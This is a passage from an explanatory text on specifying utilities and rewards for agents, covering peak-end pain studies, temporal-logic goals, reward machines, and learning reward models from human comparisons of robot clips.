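The second episode contains more pain than the first but has a better peak-end score, because it ends more gently. The third lasts twice as long as the first but has the same score, an effect psychologists call duration neglect.

Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the same pattern when people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. The participants considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The peak and the end together explained 94% of the variation in their judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3%.

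The peak-end score is a run utility, but it averages only the worst and final pain and ignores the rest of the run. It also violates memorylessness. Suppose a patient can next have pain of 8 and then 2, or pain of 5 and then 4. With no earlier pain, the first option scores 5 and the second scores 4.5, so the second is better because lower scores mean less pain. If the patient has already had pain of 10, the peak is 10 either way, and the first option is better because it scores 6 and the second scores 7. Step rewards can reproduce these scores only if the state records the worst pain so far.

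### Colonoscopy patients

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) reported on 154 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain every 60 seconds and later judged the procedure as a whole. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports a correlation of 0.67 between these overall ratings and the average of the peak pain and the pain at the end. The correlation with duration was only 0.03, although the procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes.

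The doctors neglected duration too. Their judgments of whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had a correlation of 0.05 with the length of the procedure. Asking an outside observer to score the run therefore doesn't solve the problem.

These correlations can't show that a gentler ending causes a better memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this by randomly assigning 682 patients to a standard or an extended procedure. In the extended version, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The patients did not know which version they had. All pain and discomfort ratings in the table run from 0 to 10.

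| | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the final three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The average of worst and final pain is 5.3 for the standard group and 4.85 for the extended group. This difference of 0.45 is close to the 0.5 difference between their memories. But the trial is less clear evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain, because the extended group did not have more pain in total. Average pain multiplied by length is about 99 for the standard group and 97 for the extended group. By chance, the extended group had slightly less pain earlier in the procedure, which may also have improved its memories a little.

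The effect on behaviour is uncertain. Chance could easily explain the difference between 48% and 53%. After adjusting for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings, Redelmeier and colleagues estimate that the extension raised the odds of returning by 41% (95% confidence interval 2% to 96%). Adjusting made sense because the standard group happened to include more patients who were likely to return anyway, but the main planned comparison found no clear difference.

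### How well the pattern holds up

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from studies of the peak-end pattern. Peak-end scores correlated with people's overall judgements at 0.58, which means they account for about a third of the variation in those judgements. Duration had almost no effect, and the beginning and the least intense moment mattered less than the peak and the end.

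However, the average of all moments predicted judgements about as well as the peak and end did. In the 2003 trial, average pain correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, higher than either peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) alone. The cold-water result doesn't settle which rule people use, since adding a milder period at the end also lowers the average. Comparing pain of 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 with pain of 5 throughout would help distinguish the rules, because the first episode has the lower average (2.4 against 5) but the worse peak-end score (8 against 5).

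If people report the average pain of an episode accurately and only neglect its duration, we can correct their score by multiplying it by the duration, which gives the total pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest asking for the average and the duration separately. But if people's answers reflect the peak and the end instead of the average, the calculated total can still be badly wrong.

Evidence from everyday life is also mixed. In their work on well-being, Scharbert, Back and colleagues (2025) note that some studies found an effect only for peaks or only for endings, and others found neither after controlling for the average. In their own results, the effects depended on how general the question was and on whether a "peak" or an "end" meant a moment, a day or a week. The early experiments covered a narrow range of episodes, all of them short, with passive participants and no mix of pleasant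 and unpleasant moments.

### When an episode is worth the sum of its moments

Calling the students' choice a mistake assumes some standard for judging an episode correctly. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin derive one from conditions on "instant utility", which measures how good or bad a moment feels. A neutral moment has an instant utility of 0, and pain is negative. They place three conditions on the total utility of an episode:

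- Neutral periods: adding a period that feels neither good nor bad does not change the total.
- Better moments: raising the instant utility at any time never lowers the total.
- Better parts: if an episode consists of two parts, replacing one with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

With some technical assumptions, such as continuity, preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if they rank episodes by

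∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives 0 for a neutral moment. With one rating per minute, this means converting each rating with v and adding up the results. Quality-adjusted life years use a similar sum, but with weights for states of health instead of ratings of how each moment feels.

The first two conditions already rule out preferring 8, 8, 4 to 8, 8, because adding a neutral minute to the shorter episode does not change its total, and making that minute painful cannot improve it.

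The condition on neutral periods also rules out discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, adding a neutral minute before a pain of 8 would delay the pain and reduce its weight to 7.2. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that discounting makes sense for someone about to decide, because near events seem more important, but that the total utility of an experience should not depend on when someone assesses it.

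The function v is necessary because a pain rated 8 may not be twice as bad as a pain rated 4. If we just add the ratings, three minutes at 4 are worse than one minute at 8, by 12 to 8. If v squares the size of the pain, the single minute is worse, by 64 to 48. A plain sum requires the further condition that differences between ratings are meaningful. Recording every moment therefore doesn't fully answer Cheeseman's question about where the numbers come from, because someone still has to judge how many minutes of mild pain are as bad as one minute of severe pain.

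Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin apply the condition on better parts to feelings, not activities, so they argue that it can hold even though earlier events often affect later ones. For example, whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon may depend on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. If tennis has made the person tired, the ratings for the walk are already lower. Each rating has to include every effect of the past that matters, which resembles adding memory to a state.

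### Whether order matters in itself

Under these conditions, only the time spent at each level of instant utility matters, regardless of the order of the moments. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with this neutrality about time and with separability, the assumption that one can value each period independently of the others.

The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the order of good and bad periods can affect how well a life goes. He compares a life that begins badly and keeps improving with one that begins well and keeps getting worse. Even if both contain the same amount of momentary well-being, the improving life seems better.

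Velleman thinks this ranking depends on the relations between events, although giving later years more weight would also produce it. He compares two lives that each include ten unhappy years of marriage. In the first, the person divorces and finds happiness with someone else. In the second, those years lead to a happy marriage with the same partner. The unhappy years are wasted in the first life, but in the second they contribute to the later happiness. Their value therefore depends on what follows, which conflicts with the condition on better parts.

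One reply is that the two lives would feel different. Someone whose marriage recovers may feel proud of it, and someone whose life is getting worse may feel regret, so the ratings would already reflect the order.

But the reply doesn't cover Velleman's comparison, which assumes equal momentary well-being, so it leaves open whether one life can go better than another without feeling better. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin allow for that possibility, since they apply their theory only where someone has already decided that how an experience feels is a relevant standard. Adding up moments is therefore more plausible for a half-hour medical procedure than for a marriage.

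The pain experiments give Velleman's view little support. Thirty extra seconds in slightly warmer water don't change the meaning of the previous minute, and his view doesn't require anyone to ignore how long an unhappy marriage lasted. A designer who accepts his view can express it with a run utility. To score each year separately instead, the designer would have to record in the state whether the present happiness grew out of the earlier trouble.

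### Predicting choices and acting for someone

An agent might use a score to predict what a person will choose or to decide what to do for them. Remembered pain is often the better predictor of choice. In the 2003 trial, 45% of patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences returned for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad.

People's judgments also depend on how the episodes are presented. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that people who compare descriptions of a long and a short episode side by side almost always choose the one with less pain, but when they rate the descriptions one at a time, most follow the peak-end pattern. An agent that predicts choices therefore needs to account for whether the person will compare the options directly or rely on separate impressions.

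Remembered pain is a poor guide for an agent that acts on someone's behalf. An hour of pain at 8 followed by a minute at 1 has a peak-end score of 4.5, while a single minute at 8 has a worse score of 8. An agent that minimised this score would have no reason to finish a painful procedure quickly. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give the example of a patient with amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock every time, so he is indifferent between them, but a helpful agent would still use the safe one.

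Memories can still matter, because they may distress the patient or put them off a test that could save their life. An agent can account for these later effects by scoring a longer run that includes them. Suppose an extra minute at pain 2 raises the chance that a patient returns by 5 percentage points, the trial's uncertain estimate. The minute adds 2 units of pain, so it is worthwhile if the net benefit of returning, after subtracting roughly 100 units for the pain of the second colonoscopy, is more than 2/0.05 = 40 units.

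It is harder to say whose judgement the agent should follow when a patient's preferences conflict. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain just to have a better memory of the episode, but that patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one again. They leave open which preference should count. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin add that people's mistakes about their own experiences don't by themselves justify overruling their choices, given the value of freedom and the risk of abuse by those in power.

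An agent could describe both procedures, including their likely effect on memory, and ask the patient which one to use. The patient could then weigh the extra minute against the better memory, which the students in the cold-water experiment had no chance to do. But the patients in the colonoscopy trial didn't know about the extension, so the trial doesn't show whether the extension would still improve the memories of patients who had agreed to it.

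## A delivery robot: stating tasks as goals instead of numbers

In the studies of health and pain, people's scores depended on how researchers asked for them and often left out how long an episode lasted. A designer can avoid asking for scores by stating only which runs succeed. Nebel and colleagues describe this method as often more natural. It uses a run utility with only two values, which Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, call a predicate task specification:

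Ψ: R → {0, 1}.

A run r succeeds if Ψ(r) = 1 and fails if Ψ(r) = 0.

For such pass-or-fail tasks, Cheeseman's question about where the numbers come from is easy to answer. The designer can give success 1 and failure 0 without measuring anything. The scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, so any other two values would represent the same preferences, as long as success gets the higher one. Once there are three kinds of run, such as success, harmless failure and damage, the designer has to answer a lottery question to place harmless failure between the other two.

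### Reaching good states and avoiding bad ones

Two kinds of pass-or-fail task are especially common. In an achievement task, the designer lists a set G of good states, and the agent must reach at least one of them. For a delivery robot, G might contain every state with a cup of coffee on the correct desk. In a maintenance task, the designer lists a set B of bad states, such as those with an empty battery, and the agent must avoid them all.

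Achievement and maintenance tasks both need only a yes-or-no answer for each state. For an achievement task, the designer can give good states 1 and all others 0, and score a run by its highest state. For a maintenance task, the designer can give bad states 0 and all others 1, and score a run by its lowest state. The maximum and minimum rules are right for these tasks, though they worked badly on the grid. A task that depends on order, such as visiting the mailroom before the office, needs a condition on the whole run.

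When results are uncertain, the designer also has to decide what it means for an agent, and not just a run, to succeed. Wooldridge and his co-authors give three standards:

- Every run the agent could produce succeeds.
- At least one run the agent could produce succeeds.
- The agent succeeds with a certain probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of its successful runs.

Suppose one robot delivers the coffee in 99 runs out of 100 and another in 1 out of 100. Both robots fail if the task requires success in every run, and both succeed if it requires success in at least one. Only their probability of success distinguishes them. Requiring success in every run still makes sense if a single failure would be unacceptable.

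The probability of success is also the expected utility of the function Ψ, so a designer who picks the agent most likely to succeed is still maximising expected utility and still needs the probabilities.

### Coffee after each request

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, discuss a robot that should bring coffee when somebody has asked for it, but gets no credit for coffee that nobody ordered. Suppose the state records only what is happening at the moment: a request, a delivery or neither. Consider four runs of three steps:

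| Run | Desired score |
|---|---|
| Request, nothing, delivery | 1 |
| Nothing, nothing, delivery | 0 |
| Request, nothing, nothing | 0 |
| Nothing, nothing, nothing | 0 |

No rewards for single states add up to these scores, just as with the traveller who packed skis or a swimsuit. The first and last runs together contain the same events at the same steps as the two middle runs, so rewards for single states would give both pairs the same total. But the desired scores add up to 1 for the first and last runs and 0 for the middle two.

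*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes how a robot without memory may learn from such a task to always make coffee or never make it, whatever people have requested. Which one it learns depends on how often people ask for coffee and how much reward the robot loses by making it. For example, suppose that serving a request earns a reward of 1 and each trip subtracts 0.3 from the reward. If a request is open half the time, always bringing coffee earns an average of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per round, so the robot always brings it. If a request is open only a fifth of the time, always bringing coffee loses an average of 0.1 per round, so the robot never brings it. A robot that remembers whether a request is open earns an average of 0.35 per round in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

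### Writing the goal in temporal logic

Bacchus and colleagues let the designer describe the rewarded behaviour in a temporal logic, which adds words about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". A formula of ordinary logic picks out a set of states. As *Representing Rewards with PLTL* explains, a formula in this logic picks out a set of finite sequences of states, so the designer can describe millions of runs in one line. The logic looks only at the past, because Bacchus and colleagues think a reward should depend on what has already happened. Its main terms are:

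- previously A: A was true at the previous step.
- once A: A is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- A since B: B was true at some step, and A has been true at every step after it.

A first attempt at the coffee task might be "delivered and once requested". This rewards every delivery after the first request, so a single order in the morning would pay for coffee all day. To reward only the first delivery after a request, the designer can write

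delivered ∧ previously (¬delivered since requested),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula is true if the robot is delivering coffee now and, up to the previous step, had made no delivery since the latest request. If two people ask before the robot arrives, one delivery settles both requests, which may or may not be what the designer wants.

Even a simple goal such as "a tidy office" is ambiguous in ordinary English. Suppose the office is tidy at steps 2, 3 and 5 of a six-step run. Rewarding each tidy step gives the robot three rewards and a reason to keep the office tidy. Rewarding only the first tidy step gives it one reward. Rewarding every step from the first tidy one onwards gives it five, even though the office is untidy again at steps 4 and 6.

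### From the formula to a small memory

Bacchus and colleagues also give an algorithm that works out what the robot must remember. It asks what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now, and repeats the question until nothing new turns up. For the coffee task, the only relevant fact about the past is whether a request is open. A request is open after a step if

- somebody makes a request at that step, or
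- a request was already open and the robot doesn't deliver at that step.

This rule describes a small automaton with two states, "open" and "not open". The table follows it through a short run.

| Step | Event | Open before the step? | Reward | Open after the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivery | No | 0 | No |
| 2 | Request | No | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Nothing | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | Delivery | Yes | 1 | No |
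| 5 | Delivery | No | 0 | No |

The algorithm adds this memory to the ordinary states, much like the counters in Tileworld, so the reward depends only on the enlarged state and the latest event. Bacchus and colleagues prove that the best policy for the enlarged states is also the best for the original task. The designer writes only the formula and doesn't have to invent the memory.

Small changes to the formula can make the memory much larger. To reward a delivery within ten steps of a request, the robot has to know how long ago the latest request was, which takes 11 values, one for each of the ten steps and one for anything longer. To reward a delivery exactly ten steps after a request, it has to remember whether there was a request at each of the last ten steps, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values. Bacchus and colleagues point out that the robot needs this much history in such cases, so a better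 algorithm couldn't reduce it.

### Reward machines

The designer can also draw the automaton directly. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite set of machine states, with rules for how events move the machine between them and what reward the agent gets. In the main example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking the decorations on the floor by stepping on them. The machine has three states: u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (carrying coffee) and an end state.

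| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | The robot picks up coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | The robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁ | The robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| u₁ | The robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine in the same state and earns no reward. The designer must also supply a program that detects the events, which is easy on a grid but may be hard for a physical robot moving among vases.

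Usually an agent sees only the rewards it receives. Toro Icarte and colleagues let it see the machine as well, which reduces the credit assignment problem. Suppose the robot wanders into the office without coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that this step earned nothing. A learner that has access to the machine can work out that the same step would have earned 1 in state u₁, so it has already learned how to reach the office by the time it finds the coffee. Each step gives it one experience to learn from for every state of the machine. With a standard learning algorithm, this method still eventually finds the best policy, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every situation.

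Another of their methods learns each stage of the task separately, which is often fast but can be short-sighted. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the office, and another is 5 from the robot and 4 from the office. A robot that learns to finish the first stage as quickly as possible goes to the nearer machine and takes 15 steps in total instead of 9.

A reward machine has a fixed amount of memory, so it can't count without limit. It can calculate the share of holes filled in Tileworld if at most ten holes appear, because it only has to distinguish 66 possible pairs of counts (holes appeared and holes filled), but it can't if there is no upper limit. Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines and linear temporal logic, which states tasks as formulas about the future, can each express tasks that the other can't.

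Designers don't have to build reward machines by hand. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, some programs can translate several formal languages into reward machines, and others can learn the machines from data or demonstrations. Ordinary language is harder to translate because it can be ambiguous, as in the tidy office example. "Bring coffee when someone asks" doesn't specify whether two requests need two cups, whether a request expires, or what to do if the only way to the office is blocked. The person or program that translates the sentence has to settle these questions, and the designer should check the answers.

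### When two goals conflict

In the reward machine above, breaking a decoration earns 0, and so does standing still all day. Suppose the only route to the office carries a 50% chance of breaking a vase. A robot that takes it succeeds half the time, so it earns more on average than one that stands still. The rewards therefore make a 50% chance of delivering a coffee worth a 50% chance of breaking a vase, though the designer never stated that trade-off. To make standing still the better choice, the designer has to subtract more than 1 point for a broken vase. To choose that penalty, someone has to decide how bad the damage is compared with a missed coffee.

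Pass-or-fail tasks can also remove the reason to keep trying. Suppose a run succeeds only if the robot serves all 20 of the day's requests. If it misses the first, serving the other 19 scores no more than serving none.

Bacchus and colleagues avoid this by rewarding each success separately and giving every formula its own number. For example, a designer can give a delivery 3 points if it comes one step after the request, another 2 if it comes within two steps and another 1 if it comes within three. A delivery then earns 6 points after one step, 3 after two and 1 after three. This expresses a preference for speed very flexibly, but the designer has to justify each number.

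Ranking the goals in strict order would avoid such numbers. But if protecting vases always comes first, the robot will leave every request unserved to reduce the risk to a vase by one in a million. Few designers would want that, so most would still have to specify how much risk to a vase they would accept to deliver a cup of coffee.

### Goals without a deadline

Some goals cause trouble even when nothing conflicts with them. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the forward-looking relative of the logic that Bacchus and colleagues use, with terms such as "eventually" and "always". In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask which LTL formulas an agent can learn to satisfy with a guarantee. The guarantee is that, after enough practice, the agent will with high probability have a policy that succeeds almost as often as the best one.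 The amount of practice is allowed to depend on the required accuracy and confidence and on the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

They answer that such a guarantee is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run succeeds. "Deliver the coffee within ten steps" meets this condition. "Eventually deliver the coffee" and "Never break a vase" don't, because after any number of steps, a run without coffee might still succeed and a run without breakages might still fail. Achievement and maintenance tasks can therefore have this guarantee only if they have a time limit.

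The proof uses two worlds that are hard to tell apart. Suppose a robot stands before two buttons. One opens the door to the office and the other locks it forever, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Each press works with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The best policy is to keep pressing the right button, which eventually opens the door with probability 1. Pressing only the wrong button never opens it. If no press has any effect during practice, the robot can only guess which button is right.

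With p = 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 practice presses all do nothing. With p equal to one in a million, the chance is 99.9%. Yang and colleagues show that to be right with probability 1 − δ in both worlds, the robot needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For a 90% guarantee, that is 16 presses if p is 0.1, 161 if p is 0.01 and 1,609 if p is 0.001. Since p could be smaller still, no fixed amount of practice is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing learning algorithms on this problem, the algorithms likewise needed far more practice as p fell.

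A deadline solves the problem because rare events then hardly matter. If the robot has only ten presses and p is 0.001, even the right button opens the door in less than 1% of runs, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by less than 0.01. If p is large enough to matter within ten presses, the robot can learn which button is right with a moderate amount of practice.

The result covers only guarantees that hold in every possible environment, so robots may still be able to learn to bring coffee. A designer who knows that every possible result of a press has at least a 1% chance can get a guarantee without a deadline. Other methods report a minimum performance that the learned policy is certain to reach, although this minimum may be uninformative. Others replace the goal with an adjustable version that matches it more and more closely as the settings change. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning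 Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) treats these versions as proxies, because they match the original goal only at a limit that the settings never reach.

Discounting the rewards in the coffee formula also avoids this difficulty, because it gives very late successes little weight. But the designer still has to choose a number, either a deadline or a discount factor.

### Success with an uncertain target

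Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, connect goals and utilities more closely by allowing the agent to be unsure what counts as success. Suppose a customer's deadline for coffee is 5 minutes with probability 0.2, 10 minutes with probability 0.5 and 20 minutes with probability 0.3. A delivery that takes 5 minutes is certain to be in time, one that takes 10 minutes is in time with probability 0.8, and one that takes 20 minutes is in time with probability 0.3.

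These probabilities behave exactly like utilities. A robot that always takes 10 minutes satisfies the customer with probability 0.8. A robot that is equally likely to take 5 or 20 minutes does so with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.65. If we had instead given deliveries of 5, 10 and 20 minutes utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.3, the two robots' expected utilities would be the same 0.8 and 0.65.

This works for any utility function with a best and a worst outcome. The designer first rescales it to run from 0 to 1. It then never falls as outcomes get better, which is also true of the probability that an outcome meets an uncertain target. We can therefore define a target T by

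U(x) = P(x is at least as good as T),

and for an uncertain outcome X,

P(X is at least as good as T) = Σ P(x) U(x),

which is the expected utility of X. Bordley and LiCalzi prove the result from the axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954, which derive a person's probabilities as well as their utilities from their preferences. If an agent's choices satisfy these axioms, nobody can tell from the choices whether it is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

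Unlike a fixed threshold, an uncertain target can distinguish between outcomes that are all fairly good. It can also represent different attitudes to risk. If the easiest targets are the most likely, each further improvement adds less to the chance of success, and the agent avoids risks. If the target probably lies close to what the agent already has, the agent avoids risks when it stands to gain and takes them when it stands to lose, as people often do in experiments.

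The equivalence requires the target to be independent of the outcome. Suppose that on busy mornings the robot takes 20 minutes and the customer needs coffee within 10, while on quiet mornings the robot takes 10 minutes and the customer can wait 20. If half of all mornings are busy, the robot succeeds half the time. A designer who ignores the connection between target and outcome would give 10 minutes a utility of 1 and 20 minutes a utility of 0.5, and would expect the robot to succeed 75% of the time. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest setting a separate target for each situation, which people may find easier than working out how utilities change between situations.

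Targets also offer a way to combine several goals without deciding, for example, how many dollars a larger garden is worth. In one of Bordley and LiCalzi's examples, a house is worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if its location and facilities are both good enough. Suppose the probability of meeting the target is 0.6 for price, 0.5 for location and 0.8 for facilities, and that the three are independent. Location and facilities are then both good enough with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The house fails both conditions with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so it is worth buying with probability 0.76.

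### Where the numbers go

Uncertain targets don't reduce how many numbers the designer needs. In the coffee example, the designer needs the 0.8 and the 0.3 whether they are utilities or probabilities of success. But uncertain targets can change where these numbers come from. If the target is a real event, such as a customer cancelling an order, the designer can look up how many customers cancelled after 10 minutes and after 20. For tasks like this, the designer can answer Cheeseman's question well without relying on anyone's replies to lottery questions.

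But records of cancellations give the right utilities only if the designer cares solely about whether the coffee arrives before the customer cancels. A coffee that arrives a minute after the cancellation and one that arrives an hour after it both miss the target. A designer who thinks the second is worse has to adjust the probabilities, which then no longer match the records.

Many decisions have no such event to observe. Nobody has recorded how often a miscarriage followed by a healthy birth "meets the target" of a woman choosing a prenatal test. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that the answer to the usual lottery question is already a probability. Without a real target, calling this number a chance of success only renames the utility, and the woman still has to answer the lottery question.

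Even so, targets may be easier to talk about. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine three executives who are unsure of the lowest acceptable profit. The first places it between 8% and 12%, the second between 9% and 11%, and the third between 10% and 14%. If each thinks all values in their range are equally likely, a profit of 11% is acceptable with probability 0.75, 1 and 0.25 respectively, or 0.67 on average. The executives can then argue about why anyone needs at least 10%, a more familiar discussion than one about utilities. Bordley and LiCalzi expect this to help groups agree, but they report no experiments, so it remains open whether people's answers about targets are steadier than their answers about gambles.

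## Video clips of a simulated robot: learning run scores from comparisons

In the earlier cases, someone had to supply a formula, a target or answers to lottery questions. Another option is to show people pairs of short clips from runs, ask which they prefer, and have a program calculate the numbers. This partly answers both of the textbook's objections, because the numbers come from people's choices and nobody has to think in utilities.

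Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A backflip is easy to recognise, but it is unclear how to write a reward formula for one. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes the comparisons as 900 bits of feedback, about as much information as 110 characters of plain text.

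### How the robot learned the backflip

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The robot acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward predicted by a reward model. This model is a neural network that gives a number to each step.
2. The program picks two clips of the robot's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good or says that they can't be compared. The program ignores answers of the last kind.
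3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers it has collected so far.

People judge pieces of runs, but the program learns a reward for each step, so it can also score runs nobody has watched. People saw less than 1% of what the agents did.

Christiano and colleagues also hired contractors to judge clips from eight simulated robotics tasks with known rewards. With about 700 comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real rewards. Results on seven Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing.

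The length of the clips is a compromise. People need a moment to understand any situation, so judging a single frame takes almost as long as judging a short clip and provides less information. Longer clips provide more information in total but less per frame. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. By using clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human work.

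### Turning choices into numbers

To fit the reward model, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the step rewards in two clips, the rule is

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

For sums of 3 and 2, this gives 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) = 0.73, so people should choose the first clip 73% of the time. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. Equal sums give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. In chess, a similar formula predicts the winner from two players' Elo ratings.

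The program uses the rule in reverse, searching for the rewards that make people's actual answers most likely. If people choose one clip over another 73% of the time, that clip's rewards should add up to about 1 more than the other's. How consistently people choose therefore serves the same purpose as the probability in a lottery question.

People sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71, and the probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

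### Adding up rewards or measuring the shortfall

The formula assumes that judges add up the step rewards within a clip and ignore the order of the steps and what the clip leads to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall, and the second shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

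They suggest that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If the result of every action is certain,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the long-term value of a state, as on the 4×3 grid. The preference formula stays the same, except that it uses the negative of the regret instead of the sum. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses a third model, in which people add the value of the final state to the rewards but don't subtract the value of the first.

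Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and each clip shows two steps.

| Clip | Steps from the goal, start → end | Sum of rewards | Sum plus value of end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: moves toward the goal | 5 → 3 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| B: moves away from it | 5 → 7 | −2 | −9 | 4 |
| C: moves toward it from farther away | 10 → 8 | −2 | −10 | 0 |

A judge who adds up rewards is indifferent between all three clips. The regret formula predicts that people prefer A to B 98% of the time. It also predicts a preference for C over B, because the robot does the right thing in C, while the third model predicts a preference for B, because the robot ends up closer to the goal.

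Knox and colleagues tested their model by asking people to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10×10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and ordinary moves lost a few. Participants first learned the task by driving the van. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The prediction error was 0.62 for the model based on sums and 0.57 for the model based on regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. In terms of probability, guessing gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 0.50, the sum model 0.54 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model is better, but neither model explains most of what people chose.

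The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the program learned from few comparisons. With larger sets, both models always did well. The test conditions were fairly favorable to the sum model, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second round of comparisons solely to help it. Without those comparisons, the sum model had produced driving worse than random moves.

Regret assumes that judges recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks. *SP3O* (2026) objects that judges would have to know how the environment responds to every action. People may also not naturally follow any one rule. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or the design of the questions can influence which rule people use, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to do this deliberately. *Learning from Human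 Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses the peak-end pattern from psychology to model how people's opinion of a robot changes before they step in to correct it.

The sum and regret models agree if people compare complete runs that start in the same state and the result of every action is certain. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore uses preferences between whole runs, but acknowledges that this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit.

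### What comparisons leave undetermined

If judges compare clips by total reward and both clips are equally long, adding the same number to every step reward never changes a predicted preference, so comparing such clips can't reveal that it was added. But if runs can differ in length, the added number can change the best policy, as a positive step reward did on the 4×3 grid.

Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to average zero. They also removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, such as stopping a run when the robot falls over. They said such endings reveal information about the task. Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem with constants may partly explain why so many researchers use runs of fixed length.

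Comparisons of single steps also can't reveal the discount factor, because a clip with one step contains no later reward to discount.

Comparisons can also be insufficient when results are uncertain. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to earn 11 or lose 10. The risky action is better because it averages 0.5. If the win were worth only 9, the risky action would average −0.5, and the safe one would be better. In both cases, judges who compare the outcomes prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. Knox and colleagues point out that if the judges never make a mistake, their answers are the same in both cases, so the program can't use them to determine which action is best.

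This is the same limit that led von Neumann and Morgenstern to ask about lotteries. The program can overcome this limit if people choose inconsistently and do so more often when the difference is small. Judges who follow the regret model don't need to be inconsistent, because they prefer the action that is better on average even when a clip shows it ending badly.

### Errors that the program learns

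Judges' random mistakes mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but their shared mistakes do not. If most judges prefer the worse of two clips, collecting more answers only gives the program more evidence for the wrong reward.

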